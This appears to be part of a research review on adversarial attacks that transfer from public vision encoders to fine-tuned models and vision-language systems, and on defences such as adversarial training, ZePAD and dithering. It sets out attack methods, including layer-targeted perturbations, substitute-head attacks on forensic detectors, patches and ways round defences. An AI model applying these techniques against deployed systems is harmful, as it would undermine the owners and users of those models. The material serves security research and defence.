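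None of the studies cited here varies ε, area and task together on one frozen encoder. The contrast between local and whole-image attacks on dense tasks therefore comes from separate experiments with different models, perturbation budgets and definitions of success. Researchers could test it directly by attaching segmentation and depth heads to the same encoder and running the grid of strengths and areas described for classification. They would need to report separate errors for pixels under the patch, near it and far from it, because total failure in one corner and slight damage everywhere can produce the same average.

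## What fine-tuning does to inherited weaknesses

Fine-tuning gives a private model weights that the attacker hasn't seen. In the test with CLIP and DenseCLIP, the new weights apparently removed most of the effect of an attack made on the original encoder, but Zhou and colleagues' patterns still worked after full fine-tuning. An attack's success depends on how much of the public encoder's response to a perturbation remains in the private model.

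### Why an old attack can survive new weights

Suppose an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of g, the gradient of the attack's loss on the public encoder. Let g′ be the gradient of the private model's own loss. In the linear approximation, the attack raises that loss by

ε Σ g′ᵢ · sign(gᵢ) = (2p − 1) · ε‖g′‖₁

Here p is the share of ‖g′‖₁ that comes from pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. A fresh attack, computed on the private model, would raise the loss by ε‖g′‖₁. The table assumes a fresh attack needs ε = 1/255 to change the answer.

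| Share p with matching signs | Effect compared with a fresh attack | ε the old attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1/255 |
| 75% | 50% | 2/255 |
| 60% | 20% | 5/255 |
| 55% | 10% | 10/255 |
| 50% | none | no ε is enough |

Even when only 55% of the two gradients' signs match, the old attack has about 39 times the typical effect of random signs on a 224 × 224 image, if all the entries of g′ are equally large. Many studies use an ε of 8/255 or 10/255, far more than a new attack needs against most undefended encoders, so an old attack can still succeed after losing most of its efficiency.

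The signs tend to match because the two models share weights. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the encoder's gradient as a product of one matrix per layer. Fine-tuning adds a correction to each matrix, and if the corrections are small, the product changes little. But corrections can build up across layers. If each of 12 layers amplified a signal by 5% more than before, the total amplification would grow by 80%. Their theorem describes the resulting mismatch between the two models' gradients, but not how large it is in practice.

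*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) gives an older explanation based on outputs instead of gradients. It treats each output of the fine-tuned model, before conversion to probabilities, as roughly a weighted sum of the original model's outputs. A perturbation that scrambles the original outputs would then usually scramble the new ones too.

### What each method leaves intact

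If the encoder is frozen, the attacker knows exactly how far a perturbation moves the embedding. The head is the only part the attacker doesn't know, so they don't know which direction leads to the nearest decision boundary.

LoRA changes a layer's response to only a few input directions. If a perturbation shifts the layer's input by d, the output shifts by Wd + BAd. The Wd term is the same as in the public encoder. With a rank of 8 and an input of 384 numbers, A responds to only eight directions, and about 2% of the squared length of a randomly oriented d lies along them. The BAd term can still matter if B amplifies those directions strongly. Adapters, such as those in AdaptFormer, are small trainable modules that run alongside the original layers, which also stay fixed.

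Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so inherited weaknesses may not survive it. But training starts from the public weights, and the early layers probably change least because they detect edges and textures that most image tasks need.

### Early attacks and Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations

Attacks on transfer learning go back at least to 2018, when Wang and colleagues used a public model to attack classifiers that others had built from it. In 2020, Rezaei and Liu presented an attack that needed no images from the downstream task.

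*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) identifies Ban and Dong's Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations (PAP, 2022) as the first attack designed for fine-tuned models. PAP computes one universal perturbation on the pre-training images. It maximises the L2 norm of the features in a shallow layer, on the reasoning that fine-tuning changes low-level features least. If the early layers output abnormally large values, the later layers receive corrupted input whatever the downstream task.

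### The Downstream Transfer Attack

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the best layer to attack depends on how the encoder was trained. Their Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) makes a separate perturbation for each image, and measures the damage at layer k by the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked tokens:

ATCS = (1 / |T|) Σₜ cos(fₖ(x)ₜ, fₖ(x′)ₜ)

T is the set of tokens, x the clean image and x′ the attacked one. Comparing tokens one at a time avoids joining 197 tokens of 768 numbers into a single vector of 151,296, where Zheng and colleagues expect similarities to become less informative. The attack uses only the public encoder:

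1. Lower the similarity at the first layer with three large PGD steps.
2. If the similarity falls below 0.25, stop and use that image.
3. Otherwise start again, attacking all the layers from one-third of the way through the network to the end.
4. Choose the four layers where the similarity fell furthest.
5. Start once more and attack those four together.

Three ViT-Base encoders, each with 12 layers, were most vulnerable at different depths. For MAE, which learns by reconstruction, the most vulnerable layers were 1 to 3. For DINO they were 7 to 9, and for AugReg, which learns from labels, 11 and 12. These rankings are based on token similarity in the public encoder. In a separate test against fine-tuned models, attacking the middle layers was more successful for AugReg too. Low similarity is therefore a useful guide to transfer, but it doesn't always identify the best layer to attack.

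The main test used ten classification datasets and ε = 10/255. Zheng and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including errors the model makes on clean images. The table therefore adds the clean error rates, calculated from their reported accuracies. All figures are averages over the datasets.

| Pre-training | Attack | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
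| MAE | None | 17.6 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| | PAP | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| | DTA | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| DINO | None | 11.7 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| | PAP | 23.0 | 48.7 | 56.7 |
| | DTA | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| AugReg | None | 13.4 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| | PAP | 34.4 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| | DTA | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

PAP uses the same perturbation for every image, yet it matched DTA on MAE, which is most vulnerable in its early layers. On the fully fine-tuned DINO models, PAP raised the error rate by only 11 points. An attack on the wrong layers can therefore make a fine-tuned model look much safer than it is.

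The attacks also worked on dense tasks. On a segmentation model fine-tuned from MAE, DTA lowered the mIoU from 48.1 to 15.5 and PAP lowered it to 17.5. Either attack lowered the mean average precision of an MAE-based object detector from 51.5 to about 36. The detection attack changed only a 448 × 448 region in the upper-left corner, so perturbing the entire image may lower precision further.

Zheng and colleagues ran the same images through the public encoder and its fine-tuned versions and compared their tokens at the eighth layer. The tokens were more similar for attacked images than for clean ones, so the fine-tuned encoder had kept much of the public encoder's response to the attack, which helps explain why the attack transfers. The similarity was greater with LoRA and AdaptFormer than with full fine-tuning.

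### Is LoRA riskier than full fine-tuning?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA and adapters leave models more vulnerable to transferred attacks than full fine-tuning does. With the DTA attack, almost all the evidence for this comes from DINO. The MAE results hardly differ between methods, and the AugReg results slightly contradict the conclusion, but DTA was so strong that it left little room for differences. The weaker PAP attack provides much clearer support. It raised the error rate on DINO by 11 points after full fine-tuning, 36 after LoRA and 41 after AdaptFormer.

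Attack success also stayed below the ceiling in a test on an encoder with adversarial pre-training. Every attack succeeded on less than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and less than 45% after LoRA, and LoRA was almost 10 points worse despite similar clean accuracy. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) found a similar contrast with a secret-key defence, where fully fine-tuned models resisted attacks adapted to the defence but LoRA models did not.

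Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders, mostly convolutional, and ran about 20,000 transfer tests. They created many of the attacks using "proxy" models, which an attacker fine-tunes from the same public encoder as the victim model. These attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when only the victim model's final layers had been trained, but much less effective when all its weights had been trained.

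Their simpler "backbone attack", an ordinary feature attack on the public encoder, transferred better than almost all the proxy attacks. Fine-tuning a proxy on a wrong guess about the victim can therefore be worse than not fine-tuning it.

Two of their stronger claims need qualification. They report that the backbone attack beat a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only 10 queries per image, while they list budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 in their own survey of such methods. They also conclude that having the encoder's weights is as useful as knowing everything else about the victim's training. But the proxies meant to lack those weights had been fine-tuned from the same public encoder as the victims, so they had inherited most of what they were meant to lack.

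### Frozen encoders in forensic detectors

A frozen encoder gives the attacker the exact embedding, but moving that embedding a long way doesn't always change the prediction. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, each with a frozen encoder and a small trained head. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each attack changed at ε = 8/255.

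| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone attack on the embedding | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Attack through a substitute linear layer | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| SIAA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| White-box PGD through the real head | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

In SIAA, the paper's own method, the attacker trains a substitute head that places real images near the text embedding of "the image is real" and generated images near that of "the image is fake". PGD then perturbs each image to move its features towards the embedding of the wrong text. The plain backbone attack probably did worse because, with only two classes, a large shift in features may move the image further into its own class.

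The attacker needed little information to train the substitute head. Against the CLIP detector, SIAA still succeeded on 98.5% of images when the attacker had only 100 real and 100 generated training images. The success rate fell to 85% when the attacker's images came from a different dataset, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know the detector's data augmentation.

The attack's success rate against DINOv2 was only 0.62, even when the attacker had the real head. Musso and colleagues attribute this robustness to DINOv2's training objectives and its register tokens, extra vectors that absorb unusually large activations. However, Pulfer and colleagues lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 classifiers to zero with less distortion, so the robustness can't be a general property of the encoder. The forensic task may rely on features that are harder to disturb, or 14 steps of PGD may have been too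 few. A longer attack with several random starts would help decide between these explanations.

In the same study, Musso and colleagues also tested attacks on encoders other than the one used to compute them, a control that most research on inheritance lacks. SIAA succeeded 99% to 100% of the time when it was computed on the same encoder that the detector used, but only about 56% of the time when it was computed on CLIP and applied to a Swin detector, or the reverse. Against DINOv2, attacks computed on the other encoders succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time. Shared weights therefore account for much of the success, though not all of it.

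Earlier work also found that attacks transfer between separately trained encoders. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) put linear heads on six frozen encoders and tested attacks from each on the others. They chose ε = 4/255 because many models reached 100% transfer at 8/255. A high success rate at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that a model inherited a weakness, unless an attack from an unrelated encoder does clearly worse.

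### Video encoders across 24 tasks

Lu and colleagues extended the question to video, again with ε = 8/255. Their attack maximises three quantities:

- the L1 distance between clean and attacked embeddings
- a contrastive loss, which grows as an attacked frame becomes harder to match with its own clean version
- the difference between the embeddings of neighbouring attacked frames, which breaks the continuity of the video

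The attack was computed on the public VideoMAE encoder and applied to four systems that find actions in long videos and mark when each starts and ends. Three use a frozen encoder, and the fourth, AdaTAD, uses a fine-tuned VideoMAE. The table shows mean average precision on the THUMOS14 dataset. "Momentum" means that each attack step also follows the direction of earlier steps.

| Attack | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
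|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| L1 distance only | 7.6 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 21.1 |
| All three losses | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| All three, with momentum | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning preserved some performance under every attack, but the benefit shrank as the attacks got stronger. AdaTAD kept 40% of its score under the simplest attack and 8% under the strongest one in the table. The contrastive loss caused most of that drop, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the private model. On Charades, another video dataset, AdaTAD led the frozen systems by only about three points under the full attack with momentum.

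The design doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because AdaTAD is also a different detector. Lu and colleagues describe it as using parameter-efficient tuning, so its result may apply more to adapters than to full fine-tuning.

The other 23 tasks are types of question that multimodal language models answer about videos. On 20 of them, an attack on the LanguageBind encoder changed an average of 42% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers. The rate ranged from 20% for questions about changes of state to 79% for questions about fine-grained actions. These results confirm that attacks on a video encoder can harm many of its uses, but they include no comparison of different ways to fine-tune it.

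### A chosen answer after fine-tuning

Making a fine-tuned model give a particular wrong answer should be harder than making it give just any wrong answer. Lei and colleagues tested their targeted attack on ten self-supervised methods with frozen encoders, then repeated it on six after fine-tuning the encoder and head together on STL10. The table shows how often the targeted attack succeeded when the attacker trained on CIFAR10 images.

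| Encoder | Frozen (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SimCLR | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SwAV | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| VIbCReg | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NNCLR | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| ReSSL | 98.9 | 70.7 |

Only ReSSL changed much, and its rate recovered to 85% or 97% when the attacker used other images. But the six encoders in this second test were easy to attack. Lei and colleagues left out W-MSE and MoCo v3, on which the frozen test had produced much lower rates of about 74% and 73%.

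They attribute the result to the encoder's weights hardly changing during fine-tuning, but they don't report measuring that change. STL10 also has nearly the same classes as CIFAR10, on which the encoders were trained. It is unclear whether they attacked the fine-tuned model with the old noise generator or trained a new one on the updated weights, and only the old generator would test whether the weakness was inherited.

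### Does fine-tuning reduce vulnerability or only move it?

In the linear approximation, fine-tuning can weaken an old attack in two ways. It can change the signs of the gradient, which lowers p, or it can shrink the gradient relative to the margin. Changing the signs weakens the old perturbation, but a new one computed on the fine-tuned model is as effective as before. A smaller gradient or a larger margin weakens both old and new attacks.

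DenseCLIP is the clearest case of fine-tuning changing which attacks work without removing the vulnerability. It withstood most of the attack computed on the original CLIP but failed completely under one computed on its own weights. Arakelyan and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. The gap between how well white-box and transferred attacks worked on the same victim was much larger for fully fine-tuned models. If those models had become robust, both kinds of attack would have failed and the gap would have stayed small.

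There is little reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to do more than this. Its loss rewards correct answers on clean images and contains nothing that penalises sensitivity to small pixel changes. The margin might grow as the model learns its new task, which would help somewhat, but the gradient can grow as well. (Fine-tuning designed as a defence adds such a penalty or trains on attacked images.)

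Zheng and colleagues tested only transferred attacks on their fine-tuned models, so their results can't separate the two effects. John and Behmanush made fresh attacks on fine-tuned networks but had no comparison from before fine-tuning. A direct test would find the smallest ε at which a fresh attack succeeds on each image, once with the frozen encoder and a new head and again after fine-tuning. It would also run the old attack on both models.

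When fine-tuning moves a vulnerability rather than removing it, the owner of a private model still gains some protection. The attacker can no longer rely on the public weights alone and has to query the model, steal its weights or build a better substitute. The video results suggest that a more transferable attack can remove this protection.

### Dataset size, distance and length of training

More training data, a more distant task and longer training should all move the weights further from the public version. The evidence for each effect is weak because the studies rarely vary one factor at a time. The table shows DTA's success on four of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues used with DINO.

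| Dataset | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR100 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 74.8 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| SVHN | 37.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 |

SVHN consists of house numbers from street photographs, which look little like the ImageNet pictures used for pre-training. Full fine-tuning blocked most of the attacks on SVHN, while the adapters blocked almost none. The difference between the two datasets is a plausible reason full fine-tuning helped, since reading digits needs few of the features that distinguish animals and objects. But full fine-tuning protected the other encoders very little, and DTA still succeeded on 84% of SVHN images for MAE and 90% for AugReg.

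SVHN also has the most training images of the four, about 73,000, so dataset size could have contributed. Size alone can't explain the results, because CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 both have 50,000 training images and gave very different results. CIFAR100 has ten times as many classes and lower clean accuracy, so its margins are probably smaller and easier to overcome. John and Behmanush attribute lower accuracy under attack to smaller samples, but their comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the number of images and the number of classes.

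Arakelyan and colleagues found that proxy attacks worked less well on Pets and a flower dataset than on the two CIFAR datasets, which seems to contradict the high figure for Pets in the table. However, they had often fine-tuned their proxies on a different dataset from the victim's. Their result may therefore reflect the distance between the attacker's data and the victim's, rather than the distance between pre-training and the downstream task.

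A more distant downstream task may make a frozen encoder more vulnerable to new attacks, judging by the sensitivity scores of Nern and colleagues. It may also weaken old attacks when the whole encoder is fine-tuned, because fine-tuning is then more likely to change the weights those attacks rely on.

None of the studies cited here varies the length of fine-tuning by itself. Doing so would take little compute, because a researcher could save the model at intervals during one training run and test each saved version with both the old attack and a fresh one. Repeating the run on random subsets of the same dataset, with the number of training steps fixed, would measure the effect of dataset size.

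### Patches after fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole-image perturbations, and patch transfer has been measured in far fewer settings. AdvEncoder's patches remained effective after full fine-tuning of small ResNets. Universal patches made on OpenVLA also worked on its fine-tuned successor, but less well. The successor also produces movements differently, so the changed weights may not explain the whole drop in effectiveness.

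None of the studies cited here compares how well patch attacks work against a frozen encoder, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. The results for faint perturbations may not apply to patches, because a patch on a transformer works partly by attracting attention. LoRA usually changes the attention layers, including some of the matrices that determine how much attention a patch receives, whereas AdaptFormer does not change those matrices. A patch might therefore remain more effective after adapter tuning than after LoRA, even though Zheng and colleagues found the two methods almost equally vulnerable to DTA.

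## Which defences hold against which kind of attack

Like fine-tuning, a defence can make an encoder less sensitive or only stop attacks computed on the old weights from working. To show that a defence reduces sensitivity, researchers have to compute a new attack through the complete defended system, including any input processing. Reusing attacks computed on the undefended encoder tests the defence only against attackers who don't know about it or can't obtain its weights.

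Developers can add a defence when they train the encoder, fine-tune it, process the input or combine several predictions. Researchers usually design and test each defence for one kind of attack budget, so a defence that works against faint changes may not protect against patches.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Adversarial training looks for encoder weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(g(f_θ(x + δ)), y) ]

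where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. At each update, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss on the current network, and the optimiser then changes the weights to lower the loss on those attacked images. Ten PGD steps make an update about eleven times as expensive as an ordinary one. Belousov and colleagues call this prohibitive for large-scale pre-training, though *Double Visual Defense* (2025) did use adversarial training to pre-train CLIP models.

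Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the drop can be steep when a developer starts from a pre-trained encoder. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the drop on a small ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLR. (Several of them had also built the AdvEncoder attack.) Ordinary fine-tuning on STL10 gave 62.8% accuracy. Plain adversarial training with PGD gave 22.2%, and TRADES, which adds a penalty for differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, gave 50.8%.

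Training only the head on attacked images leaves the encoder unchanged, but it didn't work well. In a test on traffic signs, attacks still changed more than half of the predictions on average. This makes sense because attacks move the frozen encoder's embedding just as far as before, and a small head can do little to compensate.

### Robust versions of CLIP's encoder

CLIP needs a different loss because it often has no trained head. TeCoA (2022) fine-tunes the image encoder so that an attacked image still matches the text embedding of its correct class name. The method needs labelled images, usually from ImageNet.

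FARE, from 2024, needs no labels. It trains a new encoder f_new to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_new(x + δ) − f_orig(x)‖²

so the attacked image's embedding stays close to the one that the original CLIP gives the clean image. Since δ can be zero, this also keeps clean embeddings near their old values. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part. TeCoA moves the embeddings towards ImageNet's classes, which tends to cost more accuracy on other tasks.

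The original TeCoA used ε = 1/255, and the FARE study trained versions of both TeCoA and FARE at 2/255 and 4/255. A larger training ε gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy further. The FARE tests used attacks directly on the new weights, so they covered an attacker who knows the defence. This matters because DeACL, which has a similar loss, looked robust to a feature attack but failed against an attack through the head.

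### Why training on faint changes need not stop a patch

The linear approximation gives a rough idea of how much protection carries over. A whole-image attack lowers the margin by up to ε‖g‖₁, where g is again the margin's gradient. A patch that moves each value inside it by d lowers the margin by d × s × ‖g‖₁, where s is the share of ‖g‖₁ that lies under the patch. A model that withstands the whole-image attack therefore also withstands the patch if

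d × s ≤ ε

With ε = 4/255 and d = 0.5, the patch must account for no more than 3.1% of the gradient. A patch that covers 3% of the image is within this limit if the gradient is spread evenly, but exceeds it if the patch covers a region twice as sensitive as average. Adversarial training against whole-image changes makes the total ‖g‖₁ small relative to the margin, but nothing in the loss stops the remaining sensitivity from concentrating in one place.

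The calculation probably overestimates how well the defence works, because it ignores that a patch can raise its own share of attention in a transformer. In the direct test on a pre-trained encoder, which used AdvEncoder, adversarial training weakened the perturbation attack but not the patch attack.

A developer could instead include patches in the inner maximisation of adversarial training, which would then search over both patch positions and contents. This search is harder because a patch can lie in thousands of positions, and PGD has to optimise the contents for each one it tries. For segmentation transformers, Yuan and colleagues propose limiting how much attention any one token can attract.

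### Gen-AF, for one downstream task at a time

Gen-AF is the fine-tuning method that Zhou, Li and colleagues propose as a way to gain robustness without destroying what the encoder has learned. It has two stages:

1. Train the encoder and head on PGD-attacked images from the downstream task. The encoder's learning rate is 0.0001 and the head's is 0.005, so the encoder changes slowly. An extra loss keeps the distances between attacked images similar to the distances between their clean versions.
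2. Measure how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights of each layer change slightly. Take the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness, freeze the others and train the selected layers on clean images.

The encoder needs a low learning rate. In a test on STL10, raising it to 0.01 cut clean accuracy after the first stage from 77.8% to 24.5%.

The evaluation covers ten self-supervised ResNet18 encoders, two pre-training datasets and six downstream tasks, with universal perturbations at ε = 10/255. Under AdvEncoder's perturbation, the defended models averaged 78% accuracy with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10 and 71% with those pre-trained on ImageNet.

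The defence fails in some cases that these averages don't show. One CIFAR10 encoder, trained with NNCLR, scored 84.4% on clean images from a 20-class ImageNet task but 14.2% under PAP. The defence's success against one universal attack therefore does not guarantee success against another with the same ε.

Averaged over the CIFAR10 encoders, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.5% on CIFAR10 and from 93.0% to 86.4% on house numbers, but rose from 57.3% to 81.4% on the 20-class ImageNet task. A gain of 24 points is too large to credit to adversarial examples without a control. Running the same two stages without attacks would show how much of the gain came from the training schedule.

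Zhou and colleagues computed all these attacks on public encoders and report none computed on a finished Gen-AF model. Their comparison with other methods shows why this matters. One MoCo encoder trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 50.5%, but its accuracy was above 52% under all five attacks. Perturbations that raise accuracy are no longer working as attacks, so accuracy under them can't show how robust the model is.

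The evidence on how Gen-AF handles patches comes from one SimCLR encoder and the traffic-sign task. The Gen-AF model correctly classified more than 90% of the patched images after they had been altered with blur, noise, compression and similar operations. The same processing without Gen-AF weakened the patch but also reduced accuracy a lot. The attacker had not designed the patch to withstand either the processing or Gen-AF. A patch optimised to survive blurring, for instance one made of large blocks of colour, might be much more effective.

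### ZePAD, for several tasks after one round of tuning

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* describes ZePAD, which spreads the decision over three encoders. Two are public encoders from different self-supervised methods, which the defender fine-tunes on attacked images. The third is a private encoder that the defender trains on clean local images. Each has its own head, and the system adds up their class probabilities with weights proportional to

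c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

where m is the highest probability that the branch gives to any class. A branch that is 90% confident gets 3.7 times the weight of one that is 60% confident.

The table shows average accuracy over eleven ResNet18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. The attack is AdvEncoder's perturbation at 10/255, computed on one of the public encoders. In the last column, the defender trained ZePAD's encoders on CIFAR10 for every task and trained only the heads on the task itself.

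| Task | Clean, no defence (%) | Clean, ZePAD (%) | Attacked, no defence (%) | Attacked, ZePAD tuned on the task (%) | Attacked, ZePAD tuned on CIFAR10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| STL10 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Animals | 88.5 | 98.1 | 54.2 | 88.5 | 73.9 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 | 94.5 | 17.2 | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1 | 73.4 | 33.2 | 62.5 | 51.3 |
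| House numbers | 66.4 | 94.6 | 13.1 | 87.0 | 59.5 |

The defence clearly helps against this attack, but tuning once for all tasks, one of its main selling points, lowers accuracy under attack by 11 to 28 points on the last four tasks.

ZePAD's gains in clean accuracy look larger than they are, because the undefended baseline appears to be a frozen encoder with a new head, while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on the task's own images. In the Gen-AF study, ordinary full fine-tuning of similar encoders reached 93.0% on house numbers and 94.9% on traffic signs, almost the same as ZePAD's results. The ZePAD paper also reports that Gen-AF reduces clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but these figures seem to come from encoders with different pre-training data. For the matching ImageNet encoder, Gen-AF raised accuracy from 62.8% to 68.7%.

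In an ablation on the animals task, about 60% of the full method's gain in accuracy under attack came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't targeted. Accuracy was 35.5% for a DINO encoder with no defence, 59.4% for three encoders with no adversarial training, and 74.7% for the full method. The confidence formula contributed little, since a plain average of the three outputs did only 1.9 points worse on CIFAR10.

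In what the paper calls a white-box test, the attacker knows both public encoders. ZePAD still averaged between 52% and 89% on the six tasks, although one pair of encoders fell to 30.8% on the ImageNet task. But this attacker has neither the fine-tuned weights nor the private encoder, and the paper reports no attack through the whole system.

Such an attack could exploit the weighting. Suppose it makes the private encoder, which has had no adversarial training, assign 99% confidence to a wrong class, while the other two each assign 60% to the right one. The private encoder then gets 73% of the weight and the system gives the wrong answer. ZePAD's protection may therefore depend heavily on keeping that encoder secret.

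ZePAD weakened steadily outside its usual perturbation budget. Accuracy on CIFAR10, averaged over five encoders, fell from 79.5% at 10/255 to 57.8% at 16/255. ZePAD also raised top-ten accuracy for retrieving house numbers under attack from 57.8% to 78.0%, but this was a mild test because the attack had lowered the undefended score by only 6.5 points. The reported experiments don't include patches. A patch could well transfer between ZePAD's three branches, because they all receive the same strong change.

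### Dithering and blurring the input

Processing the image before it reaches the encoder doesn't change the weights, so this defence suits vision-language models and other systems with frozen encoders. Belousov and colleagues use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that reduces each colour channel to K brightness levels. It processes the pixels in order, rounds each one to the nearest level and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it hasn't processed yet.

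With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A pixel of 100 rounds to 127.5, and 7/16 of the error of −27.5 goes to the pixel on its right. If that pixel was 75, it drops to 63.0 and rounds to 0. If an attack raises the first pixel to 103, the error passed on is smaller, so the second pixel drops only to 64.3 and rounds to 127.5. The small change has become a large one in a place the attacker didn't choose, which breaks up the fine pattern the attack relies on. Average brightness over a wider area hardly changes, so the encoder can still recognise the picture.

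They tested dithering, often followed by a Gaussian blur, on a small DINOv2 and on PaliGemma at ε = 3/255. They used two attacks, PGD and SIA. SIA averages its gradients over copies of the image with randomly resized, flipped, rotated or noisy blocks, so that the perturbation survives processing. The table compares no processing, blur alone, and dithering with K = 3 followed by the same blur.

| Task and measure | Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
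|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| | Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 |
| Segmentation, mIoU (%) | None | 79.3 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| | Blur | 71.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 |
| | Dithering and blur | 72.1 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Depth, RMSE (metres) | None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 |
| | Blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| | Dithering and blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
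| Retrieval, mAP (%) | None | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Blur | 82.1 | 81.6 | 75.0 |
| | Dithering and blur | 77.1 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Captioning, SPICE | None | 24.9 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| | Blur | 18.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| | Dithering and blur | 18.7 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Yes/no questions, accuracy (%) | None | 95.9 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| | Blur | 91.0 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| | Dithering and blur | 90.9 | 90.5 | 88.0 |

Blur alone provides most of the protection. Dithering adds ten points on classification and seven on segmentation under SIA, makes almost no difference to captioning and question answering, and lowers the retrieval score.

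How much a defence worsens results on clean images also depends on the task. Dithering and blur lowered classification accuracy by about 4% of its original value, but raised the depth error by 24% and lowered the caption score by a quarter. For depth, dithering with K = 4 and no blur kept the clean error at 0.55, and the error was 0.65 under PGD but 1.24 under SIA. A shared encoder may need different processing for each head, which reduces the amount of computation it saves by computing features once.

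Testing a defence with an attack that ignores image processing can be misleading. With JPEG compression, classification accuracy was 52.7% under PGD but 2.8% under SIA, and the retrieval score was 82.7% under PGD but 12.8% under SIA. A diffusion-based denoiser at its high-noise setting was equally robust to both attacks, but it lowered clean classification accuracy to 80.6%.

Belousov and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker applies it in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. The researchers tried ten settings for each attack and report that the defence remained robust even in the worst case. It could do worse against a stronger attack, because the approximate gradient ignores how dithering spreads rounding errors to neighbouring pixels. The described attack also simulates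 only the rounding, although the blur provides most of the protection. Blur has an exact gradient, so an attacker could easily include it and search for smoother perturbations that survive it.

The Gen-AF study found input processing less effective. It tested nineteen operations on traffic-sign images, and AdvEncoder's perturbation kept a success rate above 40% even at the highest severity. The perturbation budget was 10/255 instead of 3/255, and the images were only 64 pixels wide, so blurring them destroys more of the content. The success rate also includes predictions that the processing itself changed, so it overstates the attack's effect.

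The two blur results together suggest that input processing works best against faint, finely textured perturbations on large images. Dithering preserves local averages, so it should do little against a patch with large areas of strong colour. A moderate blur changes such a patch mainly at its edges.

### Detecting an attack

A system can also refuse suspicious images. Without extra training, ZePAD flags an image when its adversarially trained branch is at least 0.1 more confident than its private branch. On AdvEncoder's perturbations, average detection accuracy was 82.5% on CIFAR10 and 63.9% on house numbers. Guessing would score 50% if the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images. At 63.9% accuracy, the detector would also reject many harmless images, unless most of its errors were missed attacks.

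Patch detectors search for regions with unusual texture or unusually strong features, then cover them. A detector trained on existing patches can miss one that looks different. An attacker who knows the detector can also add its score to the attack loss and look for a patch that fools both the detector and the encoder. Testing a detector only on the patches it was trained to find therefore doesn't show how well it works against unfamiliar patches or attackers who know how it works.

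### Certified defence by voting over parts of the image

Certified defences prove that no patch up to an assumed size can change the model's prediction for a given image, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

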